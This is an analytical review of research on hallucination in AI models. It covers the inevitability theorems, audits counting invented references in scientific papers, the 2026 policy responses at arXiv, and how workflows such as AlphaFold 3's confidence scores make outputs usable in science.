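A model can make infinitely many errors and still make them very rarely. Suppose users ask the first question on the list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, halving each time. A model that gets only the first twenty questions right is wrong about infinitely many, but users will get a wrong answer less than once in a million attempts. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) relies on this distinction between how many questions a model gets wrong and how often users ask them. In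 slides on that work, Suzuki describes the inevitability results as claims about the worst case.

Abstention creates another gap. Taken literally, the fourth premise would count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever it is not the correct output. But Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. They reply that once it answers a question from outside its training data, the answer is wrong in some possible world. This is true, but it shows only that the answer could have been false, which is equally true of a careful laboratory finding.

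The argument need not apply to a system limited to a fixed set of questions. A program that stores the atomic numbers of the 118 known elements and replies "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors. This shows that the theorem depends on the system being general. Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem for individual models does not apply when a model receives outside information, for example from a database or a logical reasoning program.

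### The appeal to Gödel

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* that errors are unavoidable at every stage, from the training data to the final fact-check. Their first argument uses the sentence "there exist true facts beyond the facts in my training database", which resembles the self-referential sentence in Gödel's proof. They argue that a model that produces this sentence hallucinates whether or not it is true. If the sentence is false, the model has stated a falsehood. If it is true, no fact in the database can verify it, and they count an unverifiable output as a hallucination.

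The second case is the weak one. The sentence is true, and we can support it without finding it in a database, since the training data stop at some date and events continue. The argument shows that no finite database contains every truth, but we hardly need Gödel to show that. A missing fact also doesn't force a model to state a false one, because the model can abstain.

The other arguments by Banerjee and colleagues rely on the halting problem and the closely related acceptance problem, which asks whether a given program will accept a given input. Language models of the usual design can in principle simulate any computer program, so no general method can predict, for every model and prompt, whether the output will ever end. The researchers infer that a model cannot check its output in advance and so might produce anything. But chatbots have a maximum output length, so their answers do end,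 and another program can check a finished answer before the user sees it.

They also argue that fact-checking must fail, because no procedure can turn every output into that of an ideal model in a finite number of steps. In this proof, any difference in characters from the ideal output counts as a hallucination, so even a correct answer in different words would count. The proof also concerns correcting answers, which is harder than only rejecting bad ones.

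The paper illustrates this with a prompt that asks for a sentence preceded by an endless series of countdown phrases, so the text would have no beginning. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to produce it. No such text can exist, and the models should have said so.

Both papers rule out a model that answers every possible question correctly, but not one that answers many questions, refuses others and is rarely wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which repeats the diagonal argument, describes a dilemma in which refusing "reveals incompleteness" and answering leads to hallucination. For science, incompleteness is a much smaller problem than hallucination. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf separately objects that such arguments do not distinguish harmless errors from damaging ones.

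### Incentives or architecture?

Kalai and colleagues think that better grading would help models learn when to abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that better grading cannot solve the problem, because the cause is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They argue that a transformer represents only how pieces of text occur together, not the things the text is about, and that where the training text is sparse, it fills the gap with something coherent. In their view, it has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing, so "I don't know" is just another phrase that it produces in contexts like those where it learned to. They conclude that only an external system can reliably separate truth from falsehood.

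Ackermann and Emanuilov partly misdescribe their opponents here, since Kalai and colleagues attribute the original errors to the statistics of pretraining and blame grading only for their persistence. The claim about internal states also conflicts with research that found features for known and unknown names in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma. Those features track familiarity rather than truth, so Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that the signal is unreliable. But an unreliable signal can still be useful, and training evidently affects how well a model uses it. A cause shared by all transformers can't explain why some models classified invented species so much more often than others.

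Their evidence comes from the river experiments, in which they also tested an external checker called the Licensing Oracle. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact has the form subject, relation, object. The graph contained 118,047 such facts, mostly from DBpedia, which extracts data from Wikipedia. The system works as follows:

1. It retrieves the part of the graph related to the question.
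2. A language model writes an answer using those facts.
3. A program breaks the answer into claims of the same three-part form.
4. The oracle looks for each claim in the graph and tests it against rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth.
5. If any claim fails, the user gets "I don't know" instead of the answer.

The system answered 89.1% of 16,626 questions correctly, about the same as ordinary retrieval. Ackermann and Emanuilov report no false answers to questions that the graph could not support, and say that every answer that passed the oracle's check was correct. In a second test of 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another, the system answered 89.0% correctly, again with no such false answers.

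Much of this success follows from the design. The oracle passes only claims in the graph, and the questions are about facts in the same graph, so the experiment mainly measures agreement with the graph. A language model had filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, including some river measurements. If the model invented a river's length, the oracle would pass it. The evaluation also assumed that the program in step 3 extracts every claim perfectly, which is doubtful for ordinary prose.

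The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The system failed to answer 1,818 questions correctly, so if it gave no false answers, it must have abstained on all of them. Yet the paper reports an "abstention precision" of 100%, meaning that every abstention was appropriate, while its conclusion mentions some false abstentions. *Incentives or Ontology?* also describes this measure as the share of permitted answers that were correct. In addition, the oracle rejected only 50% of the claims that broke its own rules.

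The experiment is a weak test of the incentives account. It trained only one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to abstain, by replacing the model's wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know". When Gemma abstained, it was right to do so 56.7% of the time. The experiment did not train any model with penalties for wrong answers, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues propose. Gemma's accuracy fell from 16.7% before training to about 8.5% after it, and both figures are below the 20% that the paper gives as chance. Something other than lack of knowledge, perhaps the format of the answers, may therefore have affected the scores.

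The success of an external check also doesn't show what caused the errors. A spellchecker catches typing mistakes whether they come from haste or ignorance. The oracle does fail in a better way, however. Ordinary retrieval gave presumably wrong answers to about a tenth of the questions, whereas the oracle, if its reported figures are right, refused to answer a similar share.

### When an external check is worth its cost

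The case for external checks holds whichever side of this dispute is right, because current models still make errors and a user cannot recognize them from the wording. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time and checking a claim takes five minutes. A researcher who checks everything will spend an average of 250 minutes for each error found, so checking is worthwhile if an undetected error would do more harm than losing about four hours of work. With an error rate of 12%, the threshold falls to about 42 minutes. Checking is therefore usually worthwhile for a drug dose or a premise in a published analysis, but usually not for a suggestion in an early discussion of ideas.

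A check also depends on the accuracy of its source, so errors in a knowledge graph carry over into the results. Proof checking avoids this problem for the steps of an argument, because a small program can test each step without relying on the model that wrote it. The premises still need evidence from outside the proof.

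## How much invented material has entered the scientific record?

Most measurements of invented material in science are counts of invented references. Scientists usually take their premises from the earlier papers they cite, and references are the easiest part of a paper to check for hallucination because a cited work either exists or does not.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest count so far, estimates that 146,932 invented references entered four collections of papers in 2025. The team examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from these collections. Three of them hold preprints, which authors post without peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the team sampled a random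 tenth of its recent papers.

### An estimate that identifies no single fake

The team tested only whether a work with the cited title exists. They searched for each title as follows:

1. A program extracted the title from each reference and looked for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic papers. It found 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
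3. The program extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. The team looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if Google Scholar had a clear match or showed that several papers had cited the same work.

A reference that fails all four steps may still be real, because the databases may not list it or the program may have misread its title. Before ChatGPT, such failures occurred at a fairly stable rate from 2020 to late 2022. Zhao and colleagues used that rate as a baseline and attributed only the later excess to hallucination.

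Suppose that 1% of references were unmatched before 2023 and that 1.4% are now. Out of 100,000 new references, 1,400 would be unmatched. About 1,000 of those would be ordinary failures, leaving an estimated 400 invented references. But a reference picked at random from the 1,400 would have only a 29% chance of being invented. Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths in much the same way, by comparing the total with normal years, without deciding which deaths the heat caused.

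The estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data, were:

| Collection | Invented share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central is so large that it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total. The figure for the whole of 2025 is partly extrapolated from the trend up to August.

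The method depends on the baseline staying the same. If databases had become slower to list new papers, for example, some of the excess would be real works. But separate evidence suggests that language models are a major cause. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

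Other errors would make the estimate too low. Step 4 accepts a title that several papers cite, so an invented work can pass as real once enough authors have copied the reference. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound, which is probably right, although a real paper could be counted as invented if a chatbot heavily reworded its title.

A paper with invented references typically has one or two of them in a mostly genuine list. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. We would expect this pattern if researchers accept a chatbot's suggestions without checking each one. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers. When an invented reference named a real researcher,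 it tended to be a prolific one.

### Audits that check references one by one

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) tried to confirm individual fake references. They examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three computational linguistics conferences. They considered only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, because good catalogues of both exist. A program flagged 2,950 papers that cited at least one title it could not find. The researchers then checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first confirmed fake in each paper.

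The researchers found fake references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59%, and it reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. These figures are minimums, because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt and did not check references to other journals and conferences.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 invented references from 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025. Ansari judged 66 of the references to be wholly invented and 27 to be mixtures of real and false details. Another four had a working identifier that led to a different paper. One reference gave its author as "Firstname Lastname". The data came from GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers.

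Ansari also reports that all 100 references were deceptive in more than one way. This result follows largely from the method, which assigned each reference both a primary and a secondary type of failure. Ansari did the coding alone, and GPTZero's own staff had confirmed the fakes.

*GhostCite* covers 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and reports 739 untraceable references in 604 of them. The share of affected papers rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020 to 2024 to 1.61% in 2025. That is less than double, whereas Sakai and colleagues found a ninefold increase in one year. The most likely reason for the difference is that the *GhostCite* baseline includes more ordinary human errors, some from before chatbots were in use.

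A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The team found 4,406 invented references in 2,810 of nearly 2.5 million papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he got the idea after a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary he was writing. He missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor noticed it.

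Topaz found a much lower rate of invented references than Zhao and colleagues did. He reported 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026. His team verified about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.015% of references were invented. The rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central several months earlier was 0.27%, nearly 19 times as high.

Part of the gap must come from different definitions. Topaz's team used AI to separate outright fabrications from discrepancies such as shortened titles, while Zhao and colleagues counted the whole excess of titles they could not find. Topaz's team also verified only 97.1 million of some 125 million references. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argued that the most obvious fakes are likely to be among the rest, which lacked working identifiers. Running both methods on the same papers would show how much each difference contributes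 to the gap.

Naddaf and Quill report on a sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. *Nature*'s news team screened the sample with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, and checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the rate across the whole sample held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. The true rate could be higher, because the team did not check the rest of the sample by hand.

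| Audit | Papers examined | Share affected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics conferences | 2.59% |
| *GhostCite* | AI and security conferences | 1.61% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all fields | about 1.6% |
| Ansari | NeurIPS | about 1.1% |
| Topaz's team | Biomedical papers in PubMed | 0.22% |

The table gives shares of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues give shares of references. An arXiv paper in their data has about 30 references, so a rate of 0.39% means roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. If no paper had more than one, nearly 12% of papers would be affected. Some papers have several, so the real share is lower, but it is probably still higher than those in the table. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but the audits that compare different years all show an increase.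 Topaz's team and Zhao and colleagues both date the sharpest rise to mid-2024.

### Real papers cited for things they do not say

A reference can lead to a real paper that does not support the claim. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 claims with the sources cited for them. It estimates that 16.9% of the claims misreported the source in some way and 8.0% did so seriously. In one serious case, authors stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the disorder. In a minor one, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became "42 patients".

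The 8.0% error rate is about 30 times the rate of invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. Individual studies varied widely, so the exact ratio means little, but misreporting of real sources has clearly been the more common problem. It is also mostly a human problem, since the claims date from 1984 to 2022 and the error rate neither rose nor fell over that period.

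These data end too early to show whether language models have made misreporting more or less common, and none of the audits above tested whether real references support the claims attached to them. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones, and that "we are far from being able to even detect them". Researchers could still measure how common such citations are without automated detection, by having people compare a sample of claims from recent papers with their sources, as the earlier studies did.

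Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, the genuine references also favoured productive and highly cited authors, compared with the references in similar papers. This suggests, indirectly, that chatbots chose many of the genuine references too, but it does not show that the papers misreported them.

The audits also do not measure how often summaries of research are false or how often AI research agents make up data. Models do produce placeholder results. In May 2026, arXiv gave examples of what it would accept as proof of unchecked AI output. One of them, quoted by 404 Media, was a leftover note saying that the data in a table were "illustrative" and that the authors should fill in the real numbers. A moderator can spot the note, but if the authors had deleted it and kept the numbers, the table would look like any other. No equivalent of Google Scholar exists for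 checking whether an experiment took place, so a low rate of invented references does not show that invented results are rare.

### What screening catches

Moderators at arXiv reject papers for poor quality but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that the share of invented references in them had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. But they estimate that 78.8% of invented references get past moderation, because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects.

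They also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Rates of invented references were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of journals in PubMed Central and higher in the least influential tenth, but there was no consistent trend in between.

The 85.3% measures how often journals fail to correct a paper they publish. It excludes preprints that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references. Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in publications, and the company infers that publishers catch a large proportion of them. Both findings could be true if editors reject many of the worst manuscripts but seldom check the references of those they accept. In a survey of 94 researchers for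 *GhostCite*, 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

### New rules in 2026

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output, such as hallucinated references. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, posted the announcement in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, according to the librarian Aaron Tay. After the ban, authors would have to get each new paper accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting it on arXiv.

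By July the rule sounded somewhat milder. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv would require prior peer review only in some cases, typically for three papers. He also said that arXiv uses a detection algorithm, but that such tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI systems change and authors adapt. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

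In October, arXiv also limited how many papers each author can submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit evidently did not reduce the total in its first month, though submission counts do not show how many papers contain invented material.

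Under an earlier rule, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles that no journal or conference had accepted, because so many contained AI-generated text. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found that such text was more common in reviews, but that AI-generated papers of other kinds outnumbered AI-generated reviews almost six to one. AI-generated text can be accurate, so these figures do not measure false content. But reviews do seem to have more invented references. Topaz's team found 16.7 per 10,000 reviews and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers, although reviews also tend to have longer reference lists.

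Some conferences now check references before accepting papers. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for checking by hand. The organizers rejected manuscripts with confirmed hallucinations but declined to say how many. The publisher Springer Nature said it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Taylor & Francis and Sage may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions.

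Editors and researchers disagree about what to do with published papers that contain invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the invented works. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, because an author can copy an invented reference from a database in good faith. When Topaz's team checked in February 2026, publishers had issued no correction, retraction or other notice for more than 98% of the affected papers.

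All the audits described here cover papers from before arXiv announced its ban in May 2026, so they cannot show whether the ban has had any effect. A reasonable test would be to repeat Zhao and colleagues' count on papers from before and after the announcement, especially if it included collections without such a ban for comparison.

### What an existence check can establish

The simplest way to constrain a model's output is to accept a reference only if it matches a record in a trusted catalogue. This would stop most of the wholly invented references in Ansari's collection. It also takes little work, since a program can do the first search.

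But such searches raise many false alarms. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fake in only a tenth of the flagged papers. The share was 5% among papers with one flagged reference and 77% among those with four or more. The *GhostCite* team needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 flagged references, of which 739 were invalid. Automatically rejecting flagged papers would therefore punish many authors for a misread title or an obscure source.

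Checking only titles also misses false details. One of the NeurIPS references cites a real paper, "MuSR", but leaves out two of its authors, adds another person and names the wrong conference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, for the reference details of 931 real papers. The models could search the web, but only 50.9% of their entries were correct in every field. When the models revised their entries using records from publishers and other authoritative sources, the share rose to 78.3%.

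Google Scholar can list papers that do not exist. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for one on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL 2024, that other papers have cited. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, which Google Scholar lists only because somebody has cited them. A conference's own proceedings are a safer place to check for a paper than a search engine that collects references from other papers. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on non-existent researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

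An existence check also accepts real articles regardless of their quality, including those in predatory journals, which charge authors but provide little or no genuine peer review. In *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, Florath (2026) compared the reference files of 167,727 arXiv submissions from 2025 with lists of suspected predatory journals. Of the submissions that cited anything, 1.15% cited at least one listed journal. This figure is rough because the lists often disagree and the files can include works that the submission never cites.

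The same is true of a sound paper that an author has misreported. Nearly all of the 8.0% of medical claims that seriously misrepresented their sources would pass, because the sources were real. To find those errors, somebody has to read the cited paper and compare it with the claim.

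## When does a plausible error damage scientific inference?

Scientists routinely work with errors, so a false output from a model need not ruin an inference. Suppose a thermometer's readings scatter randomly around the true temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. Nobody knows the error in any one reading, but averaging 100 independent readings reduces the typical error to 0.01 °C. Scientists can also correct for a thermometer that always reads half a degree too high, once they have compared it with a more accurate one.

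A hallucinated value is hard to allow for because it looks like the correct values around it, so nothing prompts a researcher to check it. The size and direction of the error change from one question to the next, so no correction factor removes it. Hallucinations are also more likely where training data are sparse, often in subjects that researchers know too little about to notice a mistake. Even a known error rate helps with only some uses. If a model invents 2% of the melting points it gives, a researcher can still get a good median for a thousand compounds, but one who needs the melting point of a single compound can't tell whether it was invented.

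### Mistakes and discoveries

Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, asks how scientists can draw reliable conclusions from models that hallucinate. The question covers language models, but the paper's main examples are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture, a molecule or a weather map remains. Aithal and colleagues had proposed a statistical definition of hallucination for such models:

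```
H_ε(q) = { x : q(x) ≤ ε }
```

Here `q(x)` is the probability density of the real data at the output x, and `ε` is a small threshold. An output counts as a hallucination if real data hardly ever look like it. Diffusion models produce such outputs because neural networks smooth over the gaps between distinct kinds of example, so a model may generate something that lies between two kinds. Aithal and colleagues also found that when the model's prediction of the finished output fluctuated a lot during denoising, the output was usually a hallucination. Discarding those outputs removed 95% of hallucinations and kept the vast majority of the rest.

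They tested this on artificial data, for which they knew q, but in research nobody knows q. Rathkopf objects that the unusual outputs may be the valuable ones. A protein shape unlike any in the training data could be a mistake or a discovery, and the filter would discard it either way. The definition can also miss errors, since an output may closely resemble the data and still be false of the particular thing it is supposed to represent.

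Rathkopf therefore measures error against the phenomenon that scientists are studying. In his definition, an output is a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

1. It misrepresents the phenomenon, under the usual interpretation of outputs of that kind.
2. The misrepresentation is unintended. A physicist who ignores air resistance also misrepresents a falling ball, but does so deliberately and takes it into account.
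3. The model's own generation produced the misrepresentation, which did not come from the training data or the input.

The third condition makes this narrower than the opening definition, which also counts errors copied from the training data as hallucinations. The origin of an error makes little difference to a scientist who relies on the output.

These conditions don't mention harm, but Rathkopf's first draft, from April 2025, did. It introduced the term "corrosive hallucination" for misleading errors that researchers cannot systematically anticipate. He argued that such errors are avoidable, whatever the inevitability theorems imply about hallucinations in general. In the revised paper, he drops the term and concedes more, calling generative AI "unavoidably prone to hallucination" in the abstract. He also adds two arguments for that view. One is that there are about 10^130 possible amino-acid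 sequences of length 100, far too many for any training data to settle which outputs are right. The other is the smoothing problem that Aithal and colleagues described.

Like the inevitability theorems, neither argument indicates how often errors occur. Rathkopf now attributes reliability to the whole workflow, which includes the model and the procedures that filter its outputs or qualify how scientists interpret them. The change is smaller than it looks, because what matters in both versions is whether researchers can stop an error before it affects a conclusion. "Corrosive" remains a useful word for the errors they can't stop.

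### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model published in 2024, predicts the structure of proteins and their complexes with other molecules. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it uses diffusion to generate many candidate structures. Some stretches of protein, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no stable shape, but AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a compact fold for them. A chemist relying on that prediction could design a drug to fit a pocket that does not exist.

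Rathkopf describes how the developers dealt with this:

1. They added structures predicted by an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. That model draws disordered regions as long, loose loops. The developers report that this "greatly reduced" the hallucinations but did not eliminate them.
2. They trained a separate part of the network, the confidence head, to predict how far each candidate differs from the structure found by experiment.
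3. They rank the candidates using those predictions and some general knowledge of chemistry. Candidates lose points if atoms in different chains overlap heavily, and gain points for exposing more of the protein to the surrounding solvent, as disordered regions usually do.
4. They give users a local confidence score, called pLDDT, for the area around each atom of the winning structure.

The scores come from the same network as the structures, so they would be of little use without testing. The developers tested them on proteins outside the data used to train the generative part, and low scores identified disordered regions. The top-ranked structure also became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, which would not happen if the ranking were random.

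A compact fold with a low score is still a hallucination by Rathkopf's definition, just as an optical illusion is still an illusion to someone who knows about it. But it isn't corrosive, because the user can tell from the score not to rely on that part. Errors are more dangerous when a wrong fold gets a high score, or when the user ignores a correct low score.

The case also shows that scientists can filter outputs about things they don't already know, even if filtering requires knowledge of the phenomenon. The developers did not need to know the structure of each new protein. They knew that disordered regions generally tend to be extended and exposed, and they used this to judge a particular case that nobody had examined.

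### Weather forecasts

Rathkopf's 2025 draft used GenCast, another Google DeepMind diffusion model, which forecasts the weather, as its second case. The draft attributed some of GenCast's reliability to physical knowledge built into its training. The revision replaces GenCast with SEEDS, a weather model that Li and colleagues published in 2024, and the defence now depends mainly on the statistics of many forecasts.

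Weather forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting points, because small differences grow quickly, and use the spread of results to estimate probabilities. Each run takes a lot of computation. SEEDS takes a few conventional forecasts and generates many more that resemble them, typically 512 in all.

Each of these forecasts is meant only to show a possible future, but it can still be a hallucination, because the weather it shows may be physically impossible. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a warm layer must be thicker to produce the same drop in pressure. At an average temperature of 260 kelvin (−13 °C), the layer between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals is about 5.3 kilometres thick. At 270 kelvin it is about 200 metres thicker. A forecast that combined the higher temperature with the smaller thickness would be physically impossible, though each number would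 look ordinary. There are too many such relationships to test them all, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out hallucinations in individual forecasts.

Rathkopf argues that impossible forecasts do little harm if they are neither too common nor too similar to one another, since each contributes only a small part of the result. If ten of the 512 forecasts are impossible and all ten wrongly show rain, a 30% chance of rain becomes about 32%, which hardly matters. But suppose the ten wrongly show a cyclone whose true probability is 1%. About five other forecasts should show it too, so the estimate becomes 15 out of 512, or 2.9%, nearly three times too high. A few bad forecasts therefore do the most damage when estimating the probability of rare events, which is one of the main reasons for wanting so many forecasts.

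The forecasts therefore need testing against actual weather. Li and colleagues corrected for bias and compared the probabilities with data they had kept out of training. One of their measures, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Such a test supports trusting next week's forecasts only if next week's conditions are relevantly similar to those in the test, and judging that again requires knowledge of the weather.

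### Does the defence carry over to language models?

Developers can already attach an uncertainty score to a language model's answer, such as the semantic entropy of repeated answers. But these scores lack a test comparable to the one behind pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score. pLDDT predicts a single well-defined quantity, and researchers can check it against the many protein structures that laboratories have determined. A chatbot may give a melting point in one sentence and interpret a clinical trial in the next, and no collection of reference answers covers everything it might be asked. Good calibration on examination questions is weak evidence of good calibration on a question that nobody has answered, because that question may be unlike the ones tested.

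Rathkopf discusses a more general problem raised by the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who argues that rigorous use of a model requires knowing how and why it fails. Deep neural networks seldom allow this, on his account, because nobody can trace an error to a particular step. Rathkopf replies that it is enough to know the conditions in which errors occur and to have independent knowledge to catch them. This seems right for AlphaFold 3, which is known to make errors in disordered regions of proteins. Researchers also know some of the conditions in which language models make errors, such as rare facts and partly familiar names, but these are too vague to identify which sentence of an answer needs checking.

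Rathkopf took no position on general-purpose models in the draft, but writes in the revised paper that it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow without mature knowledge of the subject. By that standard, the defence covers only particular uses of language models. A program can look up the references a chatbot gives, or run the code it writes on problems with known answers. But if the chatbot proposes a new explanation for a disease, there may be nothing to compare it with until somebody does an experiment.

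Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute put much more emphasis on the danger. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they call language models a direct threat to science. The University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers* summarizes their reasoning. Developers design the models to give helpful and convincing answers without any overriding guarantee of accuracy, and people tend to trust a system that talks like a person. They propose that scientists stop using language models as a source of knowledge and use them only as "zero-shot translators". The user supplies vetted information and asks the model to change its form, for example to turn bullet points into a conclusion, or to write code that turns data into a graph. ("Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples.)

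This rule makes checking easier because the user can compare the output with the source notes. The comparison still takes work, since a model can drop a qualification or add a cause that isn't in the notes.

Another drawback of the rule is that, taken strictly, it would forbid asking a model for a hypothesis or a mathematical proof, even when the user has a good way to test the answer. Rathkopf's approach allows a model to contribute something new if the workflow can catch its mistakes. The two positions differ less when no such workflow exists, because Rathkopf then has no defence to offer either, and restricting the model to supplied text is a sensible default.

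### Readers as the filter

Without a tested score, the reader has to notice the error. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) points out that people often judge whether a statement is true partly by how easy it is to process. Fluent writing used to take effort, which gave readers some reason to trust it. Now a program can produce fluent text with almost no effort, whether or not it is true.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific results. Inferring that a result is probably true because it looks convincing works only if true results look convincing more often than false ones. Bayes's rule shows how much depends on this:

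```
odds(true | convincing) = odds(true) × P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false)
```

Suppose that half of all new results are true, and that 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones look convincing. The odds that a convincing result is true are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a generative model makes 80% of the false results look convincing too, the odds fall to 1 to 1, even though the true results have not changed. A convincing appearance is then no longer evidence that a result is true.

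*Phantom Evidence* cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which reviewers who did not know the origin of scientific abstracts mistook 32% of those written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. A program for detecting AI text did much better. The study suggests that readers are unreliable at recognizing machine writing, but it did not test whether they could recognize false claims.

People's trust in a chatbot can depend on its manner as well as its fluency. McVerry (2026) reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more likely people were to trust it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". They also found that a website for verifying the answers could make users more sceptical.

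*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is less encouraging about such tools. Participants kept relying on a chatbot even though they could check its answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others never doing so. A warm tone made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers. Participants who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this may be partly because careful people both consult more sources and answer more accurately.

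The two studies are compatible, since a tool can help the people who use it even if others don't use it. Both concern people looking up information, and specialists reading about their own subject may do better. Still, a safeguard that readers can skip is weaker than one built into the workflow. AlphaFold 3's users can ignore a confidence score, but the program also ranks candidate structures and never shows users the ones it rejects.

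### When the output becomes the evidence

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that people who worry about AI's reliability misunderstand what it is for in science. In his view, a model only suggests ideas, and scientists believe them only after testing them. Rathkopf replies that discovery and justification are not so separate, because scientists also need reasons to think a model is reliable before they let it guide their research. This matters in practice when tests are expensive. If a laboratory can test only 20 of 10,000 candidate drugs, the model's errors largely determine which drugs the laboratory will never test.

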